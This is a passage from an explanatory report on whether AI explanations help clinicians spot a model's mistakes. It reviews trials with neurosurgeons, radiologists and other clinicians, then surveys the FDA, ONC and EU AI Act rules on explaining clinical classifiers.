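| Agreed with the model when it was right | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 43.8% | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| **Gap** | **42.2 points** | **38.5 points** | **40.3 points** |

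Seeing the model's prediction made the neurosurgeons more accurate (p = 0.002), but it narrowed the gap between how often they agreed with right predictions and how often they agreed with wrong ones, because agreement rose more for the wrong ones. They still showed some judgement about when to change their minds, switching in 36 of the 94 cases where only the model had been right and in 8 of the 50 where only they had been right.

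The colour maps made little difference to accuracy (p = 0.35). They led the neurosurgeons to change only 13 of the 759 decisions, nine for the better. In interviews, some said the maps showed where the model had looked but not what it had found there or why it mattered.

The agreement rates for wrong predictions come from only three scans, so other mistakes might have given quite different results. The neurosurgeons also saw the colour maps only after answering twice, and Jin, Fatehi and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to change an answer by then. The maps might have had more influence if they had appeared with the predictions.

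### Trust in a model and trust in one prediction

A pathologist can trust a classifier in general but reject one of its predictions when the report contains evidence that the classifier missed. An explanation can also affect trust in the classifier and trust in a prediction differently. If it reveals that B relies on the oncology clinic's name, the pathologist should trust B less in general, but has no new reason to doubt its predictions on reports that don't mention the clinic.

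The neurosurgeons also rated their trust in the model from 0 to 10. The average rating was 5.3 before they knew anything about the model, 6.7 after they saw its performance figures, and 6.6 after they had used it and its explanations on the 25 scans. Although the average barely changed with use, the ratings became more spread out, which suggests that some neurosurgeons gained trust while others lost it.

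These ratings don't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model's predictions, because the neurosurgeons saw both in the same period. But when asked why they would check an explanation, they most often chose "to build and calibrate my trust in this AI". On average, seeing a table of performance figures had changed their trust more than seeing 25 explained predictions did.

### Written explanations and heat maps for chest X-rays

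Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once*, tested whether written explanations work better than pictures. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students with training in reading chest X-rays. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions:

- an AI system's suggestion, such as "pneumonia", with no explanation
- the suggestion and a saliency map, which highlights the regions that influenced the system
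- the suggestion and a written explanation
- the suggestion and both kinds of explanation

The suggestions were right 70% of the time in every condition. Participants believed they were using four different systems, but the same image classifier made all the suggestions.

Three radiologists had also rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. This rating is different from faithfulness, because an explanation can describe an X-ray correctly without reflecting how the system reached its answer. It also doesn't depend on whether the suggestion is right, since the system can wrongly suggest pneumonia but still describe the lungs mostly accurately.

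Participants were about equally accurate in the four conditions across all the X-rays, but their accuracy differed between conditions when the researchers separated right suggestions from wrong ones. The table shows these differences in percentage points.

| Situation | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion wrong | Text against saliency maps | −6.2 |
| Suggestion wrong | Text against both together | −7.3 |
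| Suggestion right, explanation rated below the median | Text against saliency maps | +6.6 |
| Suggestion right, explanation rated below the median | Text against both together | +5.7 |
| Explanation quality matched the suggestion | Both together against no explanation | +6.3 |
| Explanation quality matched the suggestion | Both together against text | +7.1 |
| Explanation quality matched the suggestion | Both together against saliency maps | +4.5 |

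All of these differences were significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple comparisons. "Matched" means that a right suggestion came with one of the better explanations or a wrong suggestion came with one of the worse ones.

Written explanations made participants agree more with suggestions, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. Participants accepted 67.3% of suggestions that came with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. The increase was larger for wrong suggestions than for all suggestions together, so the gap between agreement with right and wrong suggestions probably shrank. The effect was strongest when the text described the X-ray well but the suggestion was wrong, with participants 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree than when they had no explanation.

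Combining text and saliency maps looks promising when the quality of the explanation matches the correctness of the suggestion, but a doctor can't tell whether it does without already knowing whether the suggestion is right. In mismatched cases, accuracy was about four points lower with both kinds of explanation than with none, although the difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.06).

Participants also thought that the system with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. On average, they ranked the system with written explanations first and the one with saliency maps last, below even the system without explanations. Yet they had accepted mistakes from their top-ranked system more often than from either system that used saliency maps.

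### Six radiologists and 36 lung nodules

Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, found a similar pattern with explanations designed to follow a radiologist's reasoning. Their model first scores features of a lung nodule, such as how round it is and how sharp its edges are, and then judges whether the nodule is malignant. For each feature, it can also show a prototype, an example image of a nodule with a similar score.

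Six radiologists assessed 36 nodules. They saw only the model's prediction for a third of the nodules, the prediction and scores for another third, and the prediction, scores and prototypes for the rest. The model was wrong on half of the nodules, although its reported accuracy in normal use was 93%.

When the model was right, the radiologists did better the more explanation they had. When it was wrong, scores alone made little difference, but scores and prototypes together made the radiologists less accurate. With more explanation, their confidence in the model's right predictions stayed about the same, but their confidence in its wrong ones tended to rise, although good calibration would require it to fall.

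The evidence is weak because the researchers charted these results without significance tests, and each point is based on about 36 judgements. The three groups also contained different nodules, so some of the differences may come from how hard the nodules were to classify. The radiologists saw a single flat image instead of the full scan they normally use, which may have made them more willing to defer to the model. Five of the six still said that the scores helped them determine malignancy.

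### Step-by-step reasons from a language model

A larger, newer trial seems to give a better result. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked without help. The other three each received a different form of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

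Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 points higher than the group without help (p = 0.001) and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis (p = 0.04). The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

The results give only limited support to that conclusion. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the share of patients it diagnosed correctly from 75% to 80%, so some of the radiologists' improvement may come from better advice. A regression that controlled for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct still showed a benefit from the reasoning (p = 0.016). But the reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out cases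 in which the advice made a larger difference.

The agreement rates are a more direct test of whether the radiologists spotted errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they gave the model's diagnosis this often:

| Advice | Agreement with the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses (counting only the first) | 80.0% |

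Step-by-step reasoning didn't make the radiologists noticeably less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The list of five possible diagnoses had a worse result, even though doctors often compare several to avoid settling on one too early. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different patients in each format, and some wrong diagnoses are easier to believe than others.

### When the explanation reveals the fault

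The radiologists in these studies had to notice mistakes in individual cases. Choosing between two classifiers is more like noticing that a model has a systematic fault, as the Mechanical Turk workers did when they saw "Posting" highlighted. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised trial to test whether doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients notice such faults.

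The clinicians saw descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians were randomly assigned to see an AI model's predictions with explanations, and 231 to see the predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

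According to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), the clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 points above their baseline when they used the standard model with its explanations. Their accuracy fell 11.3 points when the model's predictions were biased, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* states that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know that low bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, but their performance still didn't recover when the explanations showed them the fault.

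The results may differ from those of the newsgroup experiment partly because the tasks differed. These clinicians were diagnosing patients, and nobody had asked them to judge the model. People comparing two classifiers have more reason to check whether a highlighted region or word makes sense. A highlighted region of an X-ray may also be harder to interpret than a highlighted word.

### Clinicians' own reports of trust

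Much of the research measures trust by asking clinicians about it. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found ten that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, three found no effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation. The reviewers rated all ten studies as having at least a moderate risk of bias.

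These totals are a poor guide to how often explanations increase trust. One of the five positive studies did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Another, the survey of pathologists by Evans and colleagues, recorded opinions. One of the three studies listed as finding no effect had only two participants and mainly developed a way to measure trust.

An increase in trust is good only if clinicians trusted the system too little to begin with. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study by Naiseh and others of 41 medical practitioners and an AI system for chemotherapy prescriptions. The participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations. If we judged explanations by the number of studies in which trust rose, this study would still count as a success.

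In earlier interviews, Naiseh and others found two reasons explanations fail to improve calibration. Some clinicians skipped the explanations because they were slow to read, too complex or seemingly redundant. Others misunderstood the explanations or used them only to confirm what they already thought. Making explanations longer might reduce misunderstanding but would give clinicians more reason to skip them.

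Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared three types of explanation with 39 nurses and physicians. Their model predicts whether a hospital patient is likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For five artificial patients, the participants saw:

- an attribution, which scores measurements such as heart rate
- a counterfactual, which shows how the measurements would have to change to alter the prediction
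- a rule, which lists conditions that are enough to produce the prediction

After each explanation, participants rated whether it had increased their trust in the model, whether it had increased their understanding of the model, and whether they understood the explanation itself. These three measures are self-reported. The researchers observed a fourth directly by asking participants to rank the five measurements that best indicated the patient's risk and counting how many ranks changed after each explanation.

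| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model increased (−2 to +2) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Understanding of the model increased (−2 to +2) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Explanation understood (−2 to +2) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ranks changed (observed) | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions did significantly better than the other two types of explanation on every measure in the table. They may have changed more rankings because they showed more information. The researchers added any measurement that appeared in one of the other explanations, so attributions contained 5.6 measurements on average, compared with 3.8 for counterfactuals and 3.8 conditions for rules.

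The study can't show whether any of the three improved calibration. The model identified all five patients as high-risk, and an expert had confirmed that they looked high-risk, so participants never had a false alarm to reject. A change in ranking shows that an explanation influenced someone, but not that it improved the ranking.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review of explanations for medical images, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight is the experiment with the neurosurgeons.

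### Accuracy and trust in a text classifier

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) tested text classifiers in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, but with 286 people recruited online instead of clinicians. The participants sorted 15 tweets into "offensive" and "not offensive", then sorted them again with a classifier's predictions on the screen and filled in a questionnaire about trust.

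The researchers used three classifiers, which were right on 97%, 76% and 3% of tweets. The least accurate was a copy of the most accurate, but trained on reversed labels. Each participant used one classifier and saw tweets with either the four words that most influenced each prediction highlighted, four random words highlighted, or nothing highlighted. The table gives the average trust scores, where higher means more trust.

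| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **97%** | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| **76%** | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| **3%** | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. No version of a less accurate classifier had a higher trust score than any version of a more accurate one, and good explanations didn't make people trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong. Highlighting words didn't increase trust in any of the classifiers. It lowered trust in the best one, and highlighting random words lowered trust in the middle one.

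People could judge the accuracy for themselves because they had just read and sorted the same tweets. It is harder to judge a classifier on new pathology reports, some of which even specialists find hard to label. The differences in accuracy in the tweet study were also far larger than the hospital's four points.

Without highlighting, people trusted the 97%-accurate classifier 0.4 points more than the 76%-accurate one. When the influential words were highlighted, the difference was only 0.1 points. These faithful explanations may therefore have made a large difference in accuracy harder to see. But each group had about 32 people, so the change could easily be due to chance.

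Papenmeier and colleagues also measured trust from behaviour, by counting how often people changed a correct answer to match a wrong prediction. With the 97%-accurate classifier, people did this in 36% of the possible cases when they saw the influential words highlighted, 17% when they saw random words highlighted and 6% when they saw no highlighting. Yet the people who saw no highlighting had reported the most trust. A hospital that surveyed its pathologists could therefore conclude that explanations had made them more cautious when they had become easier to mislead.

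This result is uncertain because each participant saw only one wrong prediction from the 97% classifier. With the 76% classifier, which made three or four mistakes per set, the rates were almost the same with and without highlighting, at 11% to 13%. The researchers call the behavioural results ambiguous and say the measure needs further validation.

### What this means for a choice between two models

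Over-reliance doesn't necessarily stop someone from choosing the better of two models. If explanations raise a pathologist's trust in A and B equally, the choice still depends on whatever differences the pathologist can see. But explanations rarely made clinicians better at recognising mistakes, which is more worrying because the less accurate classifier is the one that makes more of them.

The increases in trust may also be unequal. The doctors and students who judged the chest X-rays thought that two equally accurate systems differed in accuracy by 17%, apparently because one gave written explanations and the other gave heat maps. If vendor A highlights words and vendor B writes fluent explanations, a similar bias could easily hide A's four-point advantage. A hospital should therefore ask for both classifiers' explanations in the same format, or have someone convert them.

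The same caution applies to a trial in which pathologists work with each classifier for a month. Suppose B has the persuasive explanations from the worked table, A has none, and the acceptance rates match those in the table. Pathologists would accept 84% of B's predictions and 76% of A's. They would also give more correct final answers with B (86%) than with A (79%), although A is the more accurate classifier. If A had the same explanations, 88% of their final answers with A would be correct. A hospital that didn't give both classifiers the same explanations would therefore buy the less accurate one, because its trial would have measured how persuasive the explanations were.

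## What do the rules for clinical software require an explanation to do?

Regulators influence what a vendor has to tell a hospital about a classifier before anyone there tries it. Their rules cover the reasons for a single output, such as the words that led classifier B to label a report "cancer", as well as overall performance, such as B's accuracy on a described set of reports. Information about overall performance is usually more useful to a hospital choosing between A and B. The rules that apply depend mostly on how the vendor intends the output to be used, so the same program can be a regulated medical device in one department and unregulated in another.

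### Software that a professional can check

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scanned slide or a heart trace. It must work with medical information and support or give recommendations to a health care professional. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

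A program that grades slides can't qualify for the exemption because it analyses an image, but a classifier that reads the pathologist's written report can. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), counts a radiology report as medical information, and a pathology report presumably counts too.

The guidance isn't binding, but it is the best indication of how the FDA will apply the law. The agency issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with one that made a minor correction. To meet the independent-review condition, the FDA recommends that the vendor:

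- state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- identify the input information, and explain in plain language how to obtain it and what quality it needs
- describe in plain language how the algorithm works in general, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies
- give relevant information about the individual patient with each recommendation, including any missing or unexpected inputs

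Only the last item concerns a single output. The others could help a hospital compare products, especially the description of the data, which should let a professional judge whether the data represent their own patients. If a Kentucky registry had read that its classifier was trained on Seattle reports, it would have had good reason to test the classifier before relying on its published accuracy.

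In one of its examples, the FDA comes close to asking for a feature attribution. The software in the example reads a patient's record, including the findings of a mammography report, and lists follow-up options. The FDA treats this software as a device, partly because users get no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". The vendor also doesn't make clear which information the software used, or give details about how independent the validation data were.

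The vendor may not be able to fix the first problem by highlighting words, and the FDA doesn't name feature attribution as a solution. The FDA wants users to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. Word scores can leave that logic unclear because they may not show how a classifier handles negation. The FDA also recommends that software base its recommendations on information whose meaning the user can understand, which would be hard to claim for words like "in" and "seen".

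Software for time-critical decisions can't meet the condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has still not settled which decisions count as time-critical.

The guidance discusses automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and mentions that some developers may need usability tests. It doesn't recommend that vendors show that users reject more wrong suggestions after seeing the basis for them. So a vendor could follow every recommendation on the list with a display that makes clinicians more likely to accept mistakes, as some explanations did in the experiments on trust.

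A product that fails the independent-review condition counts as a device, and its vendor must meet the requirements for its level of risk, which usually means giving the FDA evidence of safety and performance. The vendor needs an explanation to qualify for the exemption, but a classifier that nobody can explain may still reach hospitals if the vendor can show that it works well enough.

### A disclosure rule and its repeal

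Another American rule required facts about the predictive tools in electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certifying that software, and hospitals must use certified products to take part in Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program. Under 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), as published in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), certified software had to support a list of "source attributes" for each kind of decision-support tool.

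Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule, counts 31 attributes for predictive tools. They included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks and training data, how its developers validated it, and how well it performed. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to find a plain-language description on screen or through a link.

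None of the attributes was a reason for a particular prediction, and the rule didn't mention feature attribution. But the rule may have helped a hospital choose between A and B more than a rule about explanations would have, because it made vendors describe their validation under the same headings. The hospital would still have had to read the accuracy figures carefully, since they might have come from another hospital's reports.

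ONC has now repealed the requirement. Its final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and backed down on 20 of them after public comment, but it went ahead with this change.

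ONC justified the proposal by a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In the final rule, ONC also relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to National Law Review. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement, TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

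Low use by clinicians is weak evidence that the disclosures were useless. A doctor with a patient waiting has little reason to open a page about training data, but the people choosing the hospital's software might read it once and let it change their choice. The reports of low use also came from the companies that had to produce the disclosures.

Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements, because capabilities that certification used to guarantee will now depend on contracts and market expectations. Large hospital groups can demand such facts more easily than small hospitals can. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in later rules, possibly in the next one, HTI-6.

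### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act offers no exemption in return for an explanation. It places duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI in a medical device if the device needs certification from an independent body. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs to class IIa or higher, and every device in those classes needs that certification. A vendor who sells a pathology-report classifier for such decisions is therefore selling a high-risk system. (A parallel regulation covers in vitro diagnostics and may apply instead if the software works only with results from tissue or blood samples. The consequences are much the same.)

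The Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that the device performs as intended, and instructions for use that give its performance characteristics. It doesn't require reasons for individual outputs. The AI Act adds its own requirements, and vendors can have both sets checked in a single assessment.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor must state the accuracy it found in testing, the circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This seems to require a vendor whose classifier highlights words to describe that function, but it is much less clear that other vendors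 must add such a function.

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" that overseers may take into account, which is the closest the Act comes to feature attribution. A pathologist would struggle to understand the classifier's limits from highlighted words alone, but might be able to do everything Article 14 lists without them if she knew the classifier's error rates on different kinds of report.

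Article 86 gives people a limited right to an explanation. A person can ask for one when a hospital or other user of a high-risk system bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision, but it need not score each word. The right applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as judging eligibility for public healthcare or sorting emergency patients. Medical devices qualify as high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient whose treatment followed a classifier's suggestion would usually have no claim under Article 86.

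The high-risk duties are not yet in force. Under the Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that buys a classifier before the duties apply can't count on the vendor having followed Articles 13 and 14. The rules may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly.

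### Principles shared by three regulators

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published non-binding principles titled *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles define transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. "Logic" means how the device reached a result, and "explainability" is how far someone can explain that logic in a way a person understands. The phrase "when available" allows for some devices having no understandable logic to communicate. The regulators put more weight on giving each audience the information it needs at the right moment, and on designing displays with the people who will use them.

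| | Reasons for one output | Facts about overall performance |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption, as the FDA interprets it | Yes | Yes |
| US certification rule, before repeal | No | Yes |
| US certification rule, after repeal | No | No |
| Medical Device Regulation | No | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Only a description of what the system can provide | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Output must be interpretable | Limits must be understandable |
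| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for the person affected | No |
| Joint principles | When available | Yes |

No rule in the table mentions feature attribution by name, and none requires vendors to measure how faithful their explanations are. Most of the rules require facts about performance, but none requires two vendors to test their products on the same reports. So a hospital could have complete documentation for A and B and still not know which was more accurate on its own reports.

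### One classifier, three uses

Suppose a hospital first uses classifier B to find the reports it must send to a cancer registry. In the United States, this use is probably outside device regulation, because it affects records, not patient care. The FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for software developers, explains that software for the administrative support of a health care facility is not a device. In the EU, B would probably be neither a medical device nor a high-risk system, because its purpose is not medical and registry coding isn't listed in Annex III.

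Hospitals and registries seem to need text classifiers most for this use, but these rules don't require reasons or performance figures for it. Whoever runs the registry can still set a standard, as the US National Cancer Institute does with its accuracy requirement.

Suppose the hospital uses B to sort a work queue. If B only sends probable cancer reports to the staff who code cancers, its job is still administrative, and the American statute lists laboratory workflow as an example of administrative support. If B instead decides which reports an oncologist reads first, it affects how soon patients get care. The vendor could then no longer safely call B administrative and would have to consider the decision-support exemption. B might not qualify, because a queue meant to bring urgent cases forward could easily count as supporting time-critical decisions. In the EU, the same change of purpose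 could make B a medical device and therefore a high-risk system.

Explanations are particularly weak protection when a classifier sets the order in which reports are read. When B wrongly labels a cancer report "no cancer", the report goes to the bottom of the queue, and nobody sees its highlighted words until someone opens it. The hospital needs to know how many cancers B misses and how long those reports would wait.

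Finally, suppose the software uses B's label to suggest treatments to an oncologist. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that lists approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer type identified from the patient's diagnosis and a biopsy result confirmed by a pathologist. Such a program must still meet the independent-review condition. A program that offers a single treatment instead of a list doesn't strictly qualify, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

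The oncologist can check B's part of this recommendation by reading the report. This takes a few minutes and works whether or not the highlighted words are faithful, so it is probably a better independent review than any display of word scores. The software should then show the guideline or study that connects the cancer type to the suggested drugs. Reading the report would help much less if the vendor had trained a classifier to predict the best treatment directly from past reports and outcomes. The oncologist would know what text the classifier was given but not why it recommended one drug over another, so the description of its data and validation would matter much more.

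In the EU, the treatment version is a medical device. It may be in one of the highest risk classes because a wrong cancer treatment can cause serious harm. Articles 13 and 14 will apply to it from August 2028.

### What clinicians and pathologists ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine, who asked for something close to the FDA's list. They wanted to know which features had driven a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and where it was likely to perform poorly, for example on patients who were rare in its training data. Many saw explanations as a way to justify a decision to colleagues and patients.

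Ten people from two acute specialties can't represent pathologists, who usually have more time and work from a specimen or a report. The interviews also recorded what clinicians believed would help, and the neurosurgeons and radiologists in later experiments often valued explanations that did little to help them catch mistakes. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a stated need as evidence that meeting it makes care safer.

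Pathologists have had a say through EMPAIA, a German-led initiative in which they work with researchers and companies to bring AI into pathology departments. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), who are connected with EMPAIA, argue in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* that highlighting the inputs behind a result is only a first step. They want interfaces that put a result in context and let pathologists ask "what if" questions.

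Their article is about slide images, but this request is much easier to meet for text. A pathologist could delete a suspicious word and run B again, or move the negation in "no evidence of carcinoma" to another phrase and check whether B's prediction changes accordingly. Unlike coloured words, such a test answers a question the pathologist has chosen, and the answer comes from the classifier itself. None of the rules requires a vendor to offer it, although it would be a sensible way to meet the FDA's independent-review condition.

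### Should the law require explanations?

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that leaving explainability out of clinical decision support threatens core ethical values in medicine. A doctor who is responsible for a decision should be able to examine the reasons for it, and patients need to understand how a system contributed in order to make informed choices. This argument doesn't depend on explanations making doctors more accurate.

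This depends on the explanations being true. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that an explanation calculated afterwards for an opaque model offers a plausible story about the output. That story may not be how the model reached it, in which case the patient hasn't been given the actual reasons. In response to the same problem, Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* that developers should use models simple enough to understand directly, which she says are often just as accurate as opaque ones.

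Her claim is most convincing for data such as age or blood pressure, where each measurement is meaningful on its own. It is harder to apply to pathology reports. A logistic regression with one weight per word is easy to understand, but it can't represent which phrase a negation applies to. If the law required a classifier like that, patients could get accurate explanations of how it reached its answers, but more of those answers might be wrong.

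*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that validated performance should matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine accepts many treatments because trials show that they help. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanation methods can help developers find faults in a model, but that current ones can't reassure a doctor about an individual decision. It recommends thorough validation instead.

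One weakness of the comparison with aspirin is that a tablet contains the same drug in every hospital, whereas a classifier's accuracy can differ from one hospital to the next. A trial at one hospital may therefore reveal little about another. Supporters of validation can answer that hospitals should test classifiers on their own reports and keep testing them, but hospitals would then again have to pay for labels, which the smallest can least afford. The variation between hospitals also makes repealing the disclosure rule hard to justify from either side of the argument, because those who distrust explanations need facts about validation even more than those who want both explanations and validation.

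In experiments so far, explanations have rarely helped clinicians reject wrong answers, which supports the sceptics' view of individual decisions. That is a reason not to treat highlighted words as a safeguard in themselves, but it doesn't show that every explanation fails. The FDA's guidance already allows for usability testing, so the agency could recommend that vendors relying on explanations to qualify for the exemption test each product with some wrong recommendations and show that professionals reject more of them with the explanation than without it.
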